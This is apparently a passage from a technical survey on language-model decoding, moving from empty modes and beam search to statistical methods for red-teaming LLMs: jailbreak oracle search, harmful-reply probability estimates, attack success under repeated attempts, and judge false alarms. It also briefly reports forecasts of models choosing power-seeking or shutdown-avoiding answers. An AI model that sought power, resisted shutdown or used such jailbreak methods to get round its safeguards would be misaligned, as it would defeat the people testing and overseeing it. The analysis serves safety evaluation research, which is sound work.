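Stahlberg and Byrne interpreted empty modes as a serious error in the model, which they thought had a built-in bias toward short translations. The results from the story model support this interpretation. *Making the Most of your Model* describes the training stories as much cleaner than translation data and concludes that the story model's empty modes are definitely a model error. The likely cause is that training on stories didn't fully replace what GPT-2 had already learned about where texts end.

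The model's design can also contribute. The thesis cites an experiment by Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), who gave translation models a different end token for each position in the sentence. Beam search then produced empty translations much less often. A model with a single end token may apply what it has learned about later positions to the first one.

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) addresses a broader error: the entropy of language models, or how varied their text is, doesn't match that of real language. Further training can make the mismatch worse by narrowing what the model writes. The paper's method adjusts the probability of each next token according to the entropy of the text that could follow.

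But a general fault in the architecture can't be the whole explanation. Stahlberg and colleagues compared translation and grammar correction using the same architecture for both. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply, while the quality of corrections leveled off after width 10, which fits the distractor argument.

The arithmetic is the same whether a distractor's probability comes from bad data or model error. With 2¹⁰⁰ good replies, either source can make the distractor the most probable sequence if it contributes a probability of more than about 10⁻²⁹, and no realistic training could make a model that accurate. So even when a bad mode is a model error, it is almost no evidence of how good the model is overall.

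### The mode as a poor summary

Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that a model shouldn't be judged by its mode at all. A model can have a short mode without underestimating the length of translations, just as the most probable sequence of flips from a coin biased toward heads is all heads, even though the coin sometimes lands tails. They propose comparing random samples from the model with real data instead.

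They did this for translation between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. On sentences held out from the training data, the samples matched human translations reasonably well in length, vocabulary and word order. Beam search outputs were usually too short and matched less well. On separate test sentences for English and German, 1,000 samples covered only 6.9% to 9.1% of the probability on average. The samples included the beam search output for less than half of the sentences.

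Empty translations were even rarer. Depending on the language pair, 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences had at least one empty translation among their 1,000 samples, and those sentences had only 1.2 on average. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translation has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary.

A single sample isn't a good translation either. On English–German test sentences, samples scored 20.5 on the METEOR quality metric, while beam search scored 34.9. Eikema and Aziz therefore recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar on average to the rest. An empty translation is unlikely to be chosen because it resembles none of the others. With 30 samples, this method scored 31.5 for English–German. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets it averaged 26.0, compared with 24.3 for beam search.

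Their advice to judge models by samples is sound, and Yoshida and colleagues agree with it. But calling the mode "arbitrary" is too strong. An arbitrary mode would be a good translation about as often as a sample is, whereas real modes are often empty, especially for longer sentences. Length-conditional modes are also very improbable, yet most of them are fine, so low probability alone doesn't make a mode bad. It does mean that a distractor can be more probable than any good translation.

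### Beam search and evenly spread information

If modes are so often bad, a search that fails to find them may produce better text. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, call this the "beam search blessing" and link it to a theory from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the optional word "that" signals a new clause, so the next word doesn't have to carry that information too.

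They measure the information in a token by its surprisal, uₜ = −log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), and add a penalty to the usual score:

log P(y|x) − λ Σₜ (uₜ − lowest surprisal available at step t)²

The term in brackets is the discrepancy that Cohen and Beck measured, the gap between the chosen token and the most probable one. With λ = 0, the highest-scoring output is the mode. As λ grows without limit, the highest-scoring output becomes the one greedy decoding produces. A version of the penalty defined on sets of outputs gives beam search in the same limit.

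Even a small penalty can rule out an empty reply. In the earlier example, an empty reply with probability 0.001 is slightly more probable than a 20-token reply with probability 0.7 per token. Suppose the longer reply uses the most probable token at every step, so its penalty is zero. The empty reply's only token has a discrepancy of 6.55, or 42.9 when squared, so any λ above about 0.005 gives the longer reply the higher score.

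In translation experiments, exact search with this penalty nearly matched the quality of the best beam search. Translations with more even surprisal also had higher BLEU scores. On 1,000 English–French sentences, widening an ordinary beam from 5 to 500 lowered BLEU from 36.4 to 14.7. With the best combination of penalties, BLEU was still about 36 at width 500.

This is good evidence that the penalty works, but weaker evidence that it works by making surprisal more even. Length normalization alone kept the score at 35.1. The two penalties that measure evenness most directly, by how much surprisal varies, worked worst. The better ones also penalize very surprising tokens, so the benefit may come from avoiding those, as Cohen and Beck's results suggest. A word repeated hundreds of times has low and very even surprisal but is still bad text. This account also explains only why beam search avoids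 bad modes, so it is compatible with any explanation of why models have them.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

To separate noisy data from model error, researchers can compare how often a bad output occurs in a model's samples and in its training data. Ott and colleagues found that their model started copies about as often as copies occurred in the data, which suggests that noisy data caused them. The story model's data are clean, but it still gives empty endings a probability of 4 to 5 in 10,000, so the cause appears to be model error.

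A stronger test would be to delete the 28 examples with the "no output" tag from Alpaca's data, retrain the model and check whether the tag is still the mode for any prompt. An artificial language with known probabilities would allow an even cleaner comparison, because researchers could calculate the true mode and the model's mode separately. If the true mode were good and the model's were bad, the error would have to come from training or the model's design.

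Testing Eikema and Aziz's claim that the mode is arbitrary requires finding exact length-conditional modes for sequences much longer than 12 tokens. If most of these modes were good, low probability would be a poor explanation for bad modes. If most were copies and stock phrases, that would be evidence that distractors are the cause.

To test the theory of even information, researchers could ask people to rate pairs of translations that have the same length and total probability but differ in how evenly the surprisal is spread. The penalty experiments can't isolate the effect of evenness, because their penalties also change the output's length and total probability.

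## What a safety search can be looking for

A safety tester seldom cares which reply is the most probable. The tester wants to know whether a model can produce something harmful, how often it does so, or which wording of a request makes it most likely. These are different targets for a search, and hitting or missing one of them may be weak evidence about the others. Write h(y) = 1 if the judge counts the reply y as harmful. The search could then be for any of the following:

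- The mode is the most probable reply of any kind: ŷ = argmax P(y|x).
- A harmful reply above a likelihood threshold τ is any reply y with h(y) = 1 and P(y|x) ≥ τ. Either such a reply exists or it doesn't.
- The total harmful probability is R(x) = Σ P(y|x), summed over every reply with h(y) = 1. It equals the chance that one sampled reply is harmful.
- The most dangerous prompt is x* = argmax R(x), where x ranges over a set of prompts such as all rewordings of one request.

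Missing the mode is itself a failure only when the goal is to find the mode. If the mode is a refusal, finding it doesn't answer any of the other questions. If the mode is harmful, a search that misses it may still find another harmful reply above the threshold. A tester can also estimate R(x) from random samples without looking for the mode.

### Two models that a beam ranks the wrong way round

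Suppose two models receive the same harmful request. Both refuse with one fixed sentence 30% of the time, but they differ in how they divide the remaining probability.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Harmful replies | a million, at 10⁻⁷ each | one, at 10⁻⁵ |
| Harmless replies | 60,000, at 10⁻⁵ each | about 7 million, at 10⁻⁷ each |
| Total harmful probability | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
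| Chance that ten samples include a harmful reply | 65% | 0.01% |

Model A's most probable reply is the refusal, and the 1/p bound guarantees that a beam of width 4 returns it. This result is correct, but it doesn't show that one sampled reply in ten is harmful. Listing more replies wouldn't help much, because even an exact list of the 60,001 most probable replies would contain only the refusal and harmless text. Drawing 29 random samples gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

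Sampling works poorly for model B, because a tester would need about 300,000 draws for the same 95% chance. But a narrow beam may well find the harmful reply, since it is the second most probable one and, if it is 100 tokens long, its tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.89.

A tester who relied on beam search could therefore call model A safe and model B unsafe, even though model A gives harmful replies 10,000 times as often as model B.

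The result for model A also depends on how the harmful replies begin. If all of them start with "Sure" and no other replies do, that prefix has probability 0.1 and a narrow beam keeps it at the first step. The beam drops its continuations later, as the probability is divided among more and more of them. Sampling a few replies from the prefixes the beam drops would reveal the problem.

Greedy decoding has the same weakness as the narrow beam. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that tests based on greedy replies falsely indicated that training had made models safe or removed knowledge from them.

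### Setting the likelihood threshold

A fixed threshold favors short replies, so Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, use one that falls with length. For a reply of n tokens it is

τ(n) = ε × (the average probability of the first n tokens of a sampled reply)

A harmful reply counts only if it is at least as probable as this average when ε = 1, but it can be up to 10,000 times less probable when ε = 10⁻⁴. The question of whether such a reply exists is called the "jailbreak oracle problem".

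To apply this to models A and B, we assume that all their replies have the same length. A sampled reply is the refusal 30% of the time, which contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the average, and the other replies add almost nothing. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the threshold is therefore about 9 × 10⁻⁶. Model B's harmful reply is above this threshold, but none of model A's harmful replies are. So even a perfect answer to the threshold question would rank the two models' risks in the wrong order.

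Lin and colleagues describe ε = 10⁻⁴ as corresponding to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations, which is misleading for long replies. If the average probability at some length is 10⁻⁵, a reply exactly at the threshold has probability 10⁻⁹, so a tester would see it about once in a billion samples. Harmful replies as a group may be much more common, but the threshold applies to each reply separately.

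### "The beam found nothing harmful"

It is tempting to argue that if a beam found nothing harmful, harmful replies must be improbable. That conclusion needs several further claims:

1. The judge was right about every reply it saw. Judges make mistakes, and if the search cuts replies short, the judge can't see what comes later. Lin and colleagues note that models often refuse at first and then comply.
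2. The beam searched the distribution that users sample from, with the same temperature and top-p setting.
3. The beam would have found any harmful reply with probability τ or more. The 1/p guarantee covers this only if the beam has at least 1/τ slots, the search runs until every slot holds a finished reply, and the tester reads all of them. A search that returns only its best reply, or stops as soon as its top candidate is complete, can miss a harmful reply that the beam had kept.
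4. If every harmful reply is improbable, harmful replies are improbable as a group. Model A is a counterexample. None of its harmful replies has a probability above 10⁻⁷, and together they have 0.1.
5. Other wordings of the request would give similar results. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harmful probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

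A wider beam helps only with finding replies above τ. The step from individual replies to the group is the most serious gap in the argument because it fails even with exact search. If the judge is reliable and the search meets the conditions in the third claim, the tester can conclude only that no single harmful reply to this prompt has a probability of 1/B or more.

### Why a hit is proof and a miss is not

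Finding a harmful reply proves that the model can produce it, whatever search method was used. That conclusion still depends on how the judge defines harm and on the decoding scheme.

Each complete reply that a search finds also narrows the possible range of R(x):

Σ P(harmful replies found) ≤ R(x) ≤ 1 − Σ P(harmless replies found)

To get the upper bound, we assume that everything the search hasn't examined is harmful. Suppose a beam of width 4 on model A ends with the refusal and three harmless replies. The probability of a harmful reply could then be anything from 0 to almost 0.7. Cooper and colleagues point out that a lower bound of 0 is also valid for their own search for memorized text.

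A search that finds nothing is informative only if it accounts for the probability it leaves unexamined, as *BEAVER* does. In its toxicity test, the average bounds for Qwen3-4B put the chance of a toxic reply between 9% and 32%. The bounds differ because the search hadn't resolved replies that held 22% of the probability. With a threshold of 0.001 for single replies, the total chance of a toxic reply could still be more than three times the lower bound.

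Lin and colleagues distinguish a search that runs out of time from one that has checked every reply above the threshold. Only the second answers the threshold question, and neither puts a useful limit on the total probability of harmful replies.

#### What random samples add

A miss by random sampling does support a statistical conclusion. If none of M independent samples is harmful, the method that Nazeri and colleagues use gives this limit with 95% confidence:

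R(x) ≤ 1 − 0.025^(1/M) ≈ 3.7/M

After 10,000 harmless samples, for example, the limit is about 0.00037. Beam search has no such formula, because the B replies in a beam are not random draws.

One of their tests resembles model B. They asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three acids. Sampling and search were each limited to 1,000 tokens. At temperature 1, with sampling restricted to the ten most probable tokens, none of the samples was harmful, which gave an upper limit of 0.052 on the probability of a harmful reply. Their guided search found harmful replies, which gave a proven lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷.

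Both results are correct, but they differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so the true probability could be negligible or a serious problem. At temperature 0.2 the lower bound fell to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. That still proves harmful replies are possible, but if the true probability were near the bound, no user would ever see one.

### Estimating the total with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues estimate R(x) with importance sampling, which draws replies from a less safe version of the model and then corrects for the difference. They make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that shifts it toward complying. If Q is its distribution and y₁, …, y_M are replies sampled from it, the estimate is

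R̂(x) = (1/M) Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ|x) / Q(yᵢ|x)

Suppose the unsafe version writes a particular harmful reply with probability 10⁻³ and the original model writes it with probability 10⁻⁷. Each time the reply appears in samples from the unsafe version, it counts as 10⁻⁴ of a hit. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach similar estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴.

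The estimate is right on average, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low if the unsafe version rarely writes the kind of harmful replies that the original model gives. For one request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly 0, while a rewording of the request had an estimated 14% probability of a harmful reply. Since every reply has some probability, the estimate of 0 means only that the samples contained no harmful reply.

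A related problem is to estimate how often a random prompt triggers a rare behavior. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines this task for probabilities too small to detect by ordinary sampling. In its setup, the model gives one fixed output per prompt, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on small transformers, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that searched over prompts often found no trigger for the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. An alternative that recombined the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how the two errors were weighted, since an underestimate can hide a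 real failure and an overestimate can waste auditing effort. Finding one failure is a separate task from estimating how often failures happen, because a search that finds none can return zero even when the true probability is higher.

### Forecasting harm at deployment scale

A small total probability of harmful replies can still matter when a model answers many prompts. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the model will produce one harmful reply on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that, for this reason, behavior developers never observed in testing will become prominent in deployment.

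Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled output shows a given behavior. If the behavior is giving a harmful reply, this is R(x). They then forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries;
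- the behavior frequency, which is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some level;
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n outputs shows the behavior, or 1 − Π(1 − R(xᵢ)).

All three depend mostly on a few unusually dangerous queries. To extrapolate to queries more dangerous than any in the test, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, s = −log(−log p). They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above s is a straight line, as + b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

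s(n) = −(log n + b) / a

where a is negative. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the top probability by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous one in 100 test queries reach a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous one in 1,000 reach 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for one query in 10,000, and about 1.7% for one in 100,000.

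#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and Jones and colleagues divided the queries into small test sets and larger simulated deployments. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

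| Forecast | Average error, line through top scores | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

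The forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. In a safety test, it is better to overestimate risk than to underestimate it. The average error fell from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

To save computation, Jones and colleagues replaced R(x) in most of these experiments with the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. A fixed sentence is a single term of the sum that defines R(x), so for model A it would give 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.1. They therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and counting any output that contained the keyword. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17. This is good evidence that the method isn't limited to fixed sentences, although a keyword is a crude test for harm.

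The method also worked for misaligned behaviors such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for a particular application) and asked multiple-choice questions about these behaviors. The average error in predicting the highest probability of a misaligned answer was 0.05, in plain probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They note that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended use.

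#### Assumptions that could break

The forecast assumes that the line through ten scores continues straight far beyond the data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that it doesn't for several common distributions of scores, including the normal distribution. On a set of natural prompts in that study, the highest deployment scores were above the fitted line, so the forecast was too low.

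The test must also include the most dangerous kinds of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 900 queries has only a 9% chance of including the trick, while a deployment of 90,000 would include it about nine times. So the fitted line would usually describe only queries without the trick.

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three powers of ten, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion in deployment would span six. They expect the method to extend that far, but checking this would require finding the true values, which would take millions or billions of queries.

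Accurate estimates of R(x) remove the need for a fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to reliably predict the worst risk among unseen queries. But they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into test and deployment sets, so rewordings of the same requests would have appeared in both. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests is probably harder.

Users can also repeat a request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how many harmful requests succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that success probabilities vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The forecast extends the result for n attempts:

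share never successful in N attempts ≈ share never successful in n × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is smaller when more requests are very hard to break. If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% survive 1,000. If every request were equally easy to break, only 0.01% would survive 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They warn that a fitted α holds only for the set of requests it came from.

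The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple changes to a prompt's text did worse than the ADV-LLM method on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. So the most dangerous prompt or method for a single attempt may not be the most dangerous for a persistent attacker.

Adaptive attackers, who revise their prompts after seeing the model's replies, are the hardest case for these forecasts. Worst-query risk is the highest R(x) among n prompts drawn at random from a known source, so it can be far below R(x*), the highest value among all the prompts an attacker could write. Jones and colleagues did not study adaptive attackers. They note that optimizing prompts directly can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of prompt or stopping at a poor solution.

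## Searching a model's replies for harmful ones

Lin and colleagues, who defined the jailbreak oracle problem, presented a program that tries to solve it at the MLSys conference in 2026. Given a model, a prompt and a decoding scheme, the program searches for a harmful reply with a probability above the threshold. A judge's scores determine which partial replies it extends first.

The tests used eight open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, each with its default decoding settings. The prompts were 128 plain harmful requests from two standard test sets, covering 11 categories of harm. The search program had ten minutes for each request and stopped as soon as the judge rated a reply harmful. The main measure is the discovery rate, the percentage of requests for which a search finds such a reply.

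### Beam search compared with sampling

For comparison, Lin and colleagues also ran random sampling and beam search, and let each process as many tokens as the guided search did. We calculated the numbers of requests in the last column from the percentages.

| Model | Sampling | Beam search | Guided search | Beam search against sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% | 9 fewer |
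| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 1 fewer |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% | 3 more |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% | 2 fewer |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% | 1 more |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% | 1 more |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% | 3 fewer |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2 fewer |

Beam search did worse than sampling on five of the eight models, but the differences are too small to show that either method is better. Vicuna gave harmful replies to most requests under every method. On the other seven models, sampling succeeded on 117 of 896 requests and beam search on 114. Eight tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as five to three 73% of the time.

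The guided search had a clearer lead, beating both other methods on every model. Across the seven models other than Vicuna, it found harmful replies to 159 requests. More than half of its lead over sampling on those seven came from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3. On each of the other five, it succeeded on only three or four more requests than sampling did.

A narrow beam is good at finding probable text, but the most probable replies of a model trained to refuse are usually refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, in eight equally likely wordings. Each wording has a probability of about 11%, so a beam of width 8 ends up holding only refusals and misses a harmful reply with a probability of 1%.

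The comparison may also understate what beam search can do. Lin and colleagues give no beam width, and they say the method returns only the most probable finished reply. A tester who read every reply left in the beam might have found more. It is also unclear how beam search used the rest of its token budget, since running the same beam again gives the same reply.

### Searches that ran out of time

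Many of the guided searches hit the ten-minute limit without finding a harmful reply, from 41.4% of requests for Llama 3.1 70B to 69.5% for the 8B version. We can work out by subtraction how many searches finished without finding one.

| Model | Harmful reply found | Ran out of time | Finished, nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 31 | 89 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 17 | 53 | 58 |

The discovery rates are therefore minimums, if the judge was right about the replies it flagged. The true share of requests with a harmful reply above the threshold could be from 24% to 94% for the 8B model, and from 13% to 55% for the 70B model. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which model is safer by this measure.

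The 70B model is slower to run than the 8B model but much easier to search. On average, the search had 2.33 tokens to consider at each step for the 8B model and 1.77 for the 70B model. The 8B model's refusals were also longer, averaging 23 tokens compared with 12. If every step offered the average number of choices, the 8B model would have about 280 million possible replies as long as its average refusal, and the 70B model would have about 950.

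Lin and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a search before release to prove that no harmful reply to a set of prompts has a probability above 10⁻⁶. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search reached such a conclusion for only 8 of 128 requests. They are more cautious when discussing limitations, where they describe the program as a tool for finding failures, not for verifying that a model is safe.

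### The effect of the decoding scheme

Lin and colleagues repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B with other decoding schemes. With top-k sampling, the discovery rate was above 90% for every k they tried (5, 10 and 20). With the default, top-p sampling at 0.9, the rate was 24.2%.

Even so, users might not see harmful replies much more often with top-k sampling. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.999, and the token that starts a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0005. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the refusal's token, so the harmful reply is impossible. Top-k sampling with k = 5 keeps both, so a search may find the harmful reply, although only about one sampled reply in 2,000 would start that way. If it does, the discovery rate counts the request as a full success, just as it would if the model complied half the time.

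For 30 of the 128 requests, the search found no harmful reply at the default settings but found one after a slight change in settings. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training may fit the default settings too closely. However, unfinished searches could explain part of the pattern. One of the alternatives, top-p sampling at 0.8, removes more tokens than sampling at 0.9, so at the same temperature every reply it allows is also possible at 0.9. Finding a harmful reply at 0.8 but not at 0.9 would therefore not be evidence about the model's safety training, because either the search ran out of time among the larger number of replies at 0.9 or the reply fell below the threshold there.

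The search found harmful replies far less often in a model that had gone through latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its internal activations. The discovery rate was 0% at the default settings, and top-k sampling with k = 5 raised it only to 2.3%, or three requests. This is encouraging for the defense, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many of those searches finished.

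### Attack prompts that seemed to fail

Researchers often test a jailbreak by looking only at the model's greedy reply. Lin and colleagues searched more of the possible replies to prompts from two published attack methods. The last column gives their results for plain requests, assuming the attack test used the 8B version of Llama 3.1.

| Model | Attack prompts, greedy reply | Attack prompts, guided search | Plain requests, guided search |
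|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 25.0% | 39.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 13.3% | 46.9% | 21.1% |

Testing only the greedy reply underestimates how effective these attacks are, especially on Qwen 3. Lin and colleagues conclude that an attack prompt destabilizes a model's safety mechanisms and opens many paths to a harmful reply.

But a full search also finds harmful replies without an attack. On Llama 3.1, searching the replies to plain requests worked about as well as the attack did with greedy decoding. To measure the attack's effect, we should compare results with and without it, using the same search. By that comparison, the attack prompts added about 15 percentage points on Llama 3.1 and 26 on Qwen 3.

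Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend this kind of baseline, in which the plain request gets as many attempts as the attack. They also show how much the number of attempts can matter when comparing attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request led one that puts it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points, but trailed that attack by 50 points after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

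### Is the threshold "once in 10,000 generations"?

The default threshold (ε = 10⁻⁴) is a ten-thousandth of the average probability of a reply of the same length, which Lin and colleagues estimate from replies to harmless prompts. They also tried two other settings on Llama 3.1 8B:

| ε | Discovery rate | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 16 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 24.2% | 31 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 31.3% | 40 |

So for 16 requests, the search found a harmful reply at least as probable as an average harmless one. Random sampling succeeded for a similar number, 15.

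Lin and colleagues equate the default with one jailbreak in 10,000 generations. For a single reply, that would be right only if the model nearly always gave the same answer.

We can estimate how far this is from the truth using the branching factor measured in *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025). The branching factor is the effective number of options for the next token at each step, calculated as e raised to the average entropy per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 1.31 on science and mathematics questions, with the same temperature and top-p setting as in the search. A typical reply of n tokens then has a probability of about 1.31⁻ⁿ.

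| Length of reply | Typical reply | Reply 10,000 times less probable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1 in 15 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 23 tokens | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 million |
| 50 tokens | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 7 billion |
| 100 tokens | 1 in 500 billion | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁵ |

A typical 50-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, so a reply at the threshold has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ and appears about once in ten billion generations.

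The threshold is probably higher than this, because Lin and colleagues use the average probability, which a few very probable replies can pull far above the typical value. For example, if 1% of sampled replies were the same stock sentence, that sentence would add 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the average, and the threshold would be at least 10⁻⁸. A reply with that probability would still appear only about once in 100 million generations.

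Even if each harmful reply has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰, a million of them could together appear once in 10,000 generations, and 20 two-way choices of wording are enough to produce about a million variants. The search stops at the first harmful reply, so its result is the same whether there is one such reply or a million.

Random sampling could test the claim. The test would take about 30,000 replies for each of the 31 requests on which the search succeeded, or just under a million in total. Angell and colleagues drew more than three million replies from the same model, so the test is feasible.

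### False alarms

A search that checks more replies gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge flags a harmless reply as harmful with probability f, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm among K harmless replies is then

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm among 1,000 harmless replies to a request is 63%. A search that stops at the first flagged reply would therefore report success on most requests even if the model never wrote anything harmful.

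When harmful replies are rare, most flagged replies may be false alarms. Suppose one sampled reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful reply but also flags one harmless reply in 1,000. In 1,000 samples, a tester should expect 0.1 harmful replies and about 1 false alarm, so only about one flagged reply in 11 is harmful.

#### How often judges are wrong

Human-labeled tests are often too small to show whether a judge's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two data sets. The best judge had false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The second data set has only 257 replies that people considered unsuccessful jailbreaks, so a single false alarm on these gives a rate of 0.4%. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge's rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless replies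 with no false alarms.

That second data set also leaves out refusals and concentrates on ambiguous replies. Most replies in a search of a well-trained model are probably plain refusals, which are easier to judge, so we expect a lower false-alarm rate in such a search.

The results from Lin and colleagues support this. In a test of its efficiency, the guided search judged an average of 9,726 sequences per prompt. If the judge had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each sequence, independently of the others, it would have raised a false alarm on about 80 of the 128 requests even with a tenth as many sequences. On Llama 2, the search flagged a reply for only 9 requests. Either the judge's false-alarm rate was much lower than 0.1%, or its mistakes were concentrated on a few requests.

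Judges can still disagree greatly about the same model. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 replies from Llama 2 7B for each of 50 harmful requests, without using a jailbreak. The table gives the share of requests that each judge counted as successful.

| Judge | One reply | 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 0% | 50% |
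| One author's reading | – | about 42% |

The first judge counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. With one reply per request, the three automated judges agreed on every reply, so a small test would not have revealed the problem. The author's informal reading relied on personal judgment but agreed closely with the Qwen3 judge on the replies they both assessed. The reading also suggests that repeated sampling found real failures as well as false alarms.

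#### Flagged replies are the hardest to judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The replies came from five attack methods on four open models. Human labelers considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints its percentages the wrong way round, but its counts and its description of the ratings both indicate that most replies were harmless.)

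On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. One was the HarmBench classifier, which agreed with human labels 88.3% of the time on one of Mu's data sets. The two results are compatible because the flagged replies exclude all the easy refusals that the first judge had correctly marked harmless. The near-chance result is more relevant to a safety search, because such a search reports only replies that a judge has flagged.

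The risk is greater if the judge that guides the search also decides whether it has succeeded, because the search then favors replies that this judge overrates. Lin and colleagues used closely related judges for the two tasks. They chose the language model behind their judge because it gave the highest discovery rate in a development test on Llama 2, 70.0%, against 52.6% for a larger model from the same family. But false alarms also raise the discovery rate, so a high rate is a poor reason to choose a judge. Going by the percentages, the test probably used only about 20 prompts.

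False alarms could account for some of the guided search's lead over sampling. The comparison gave both methods the same number of tokens, but a guided search can reuse the beginning of one reply in many others. It may therefore have produced more replies for the judge to assess, which would mean more chances for a false alarm.

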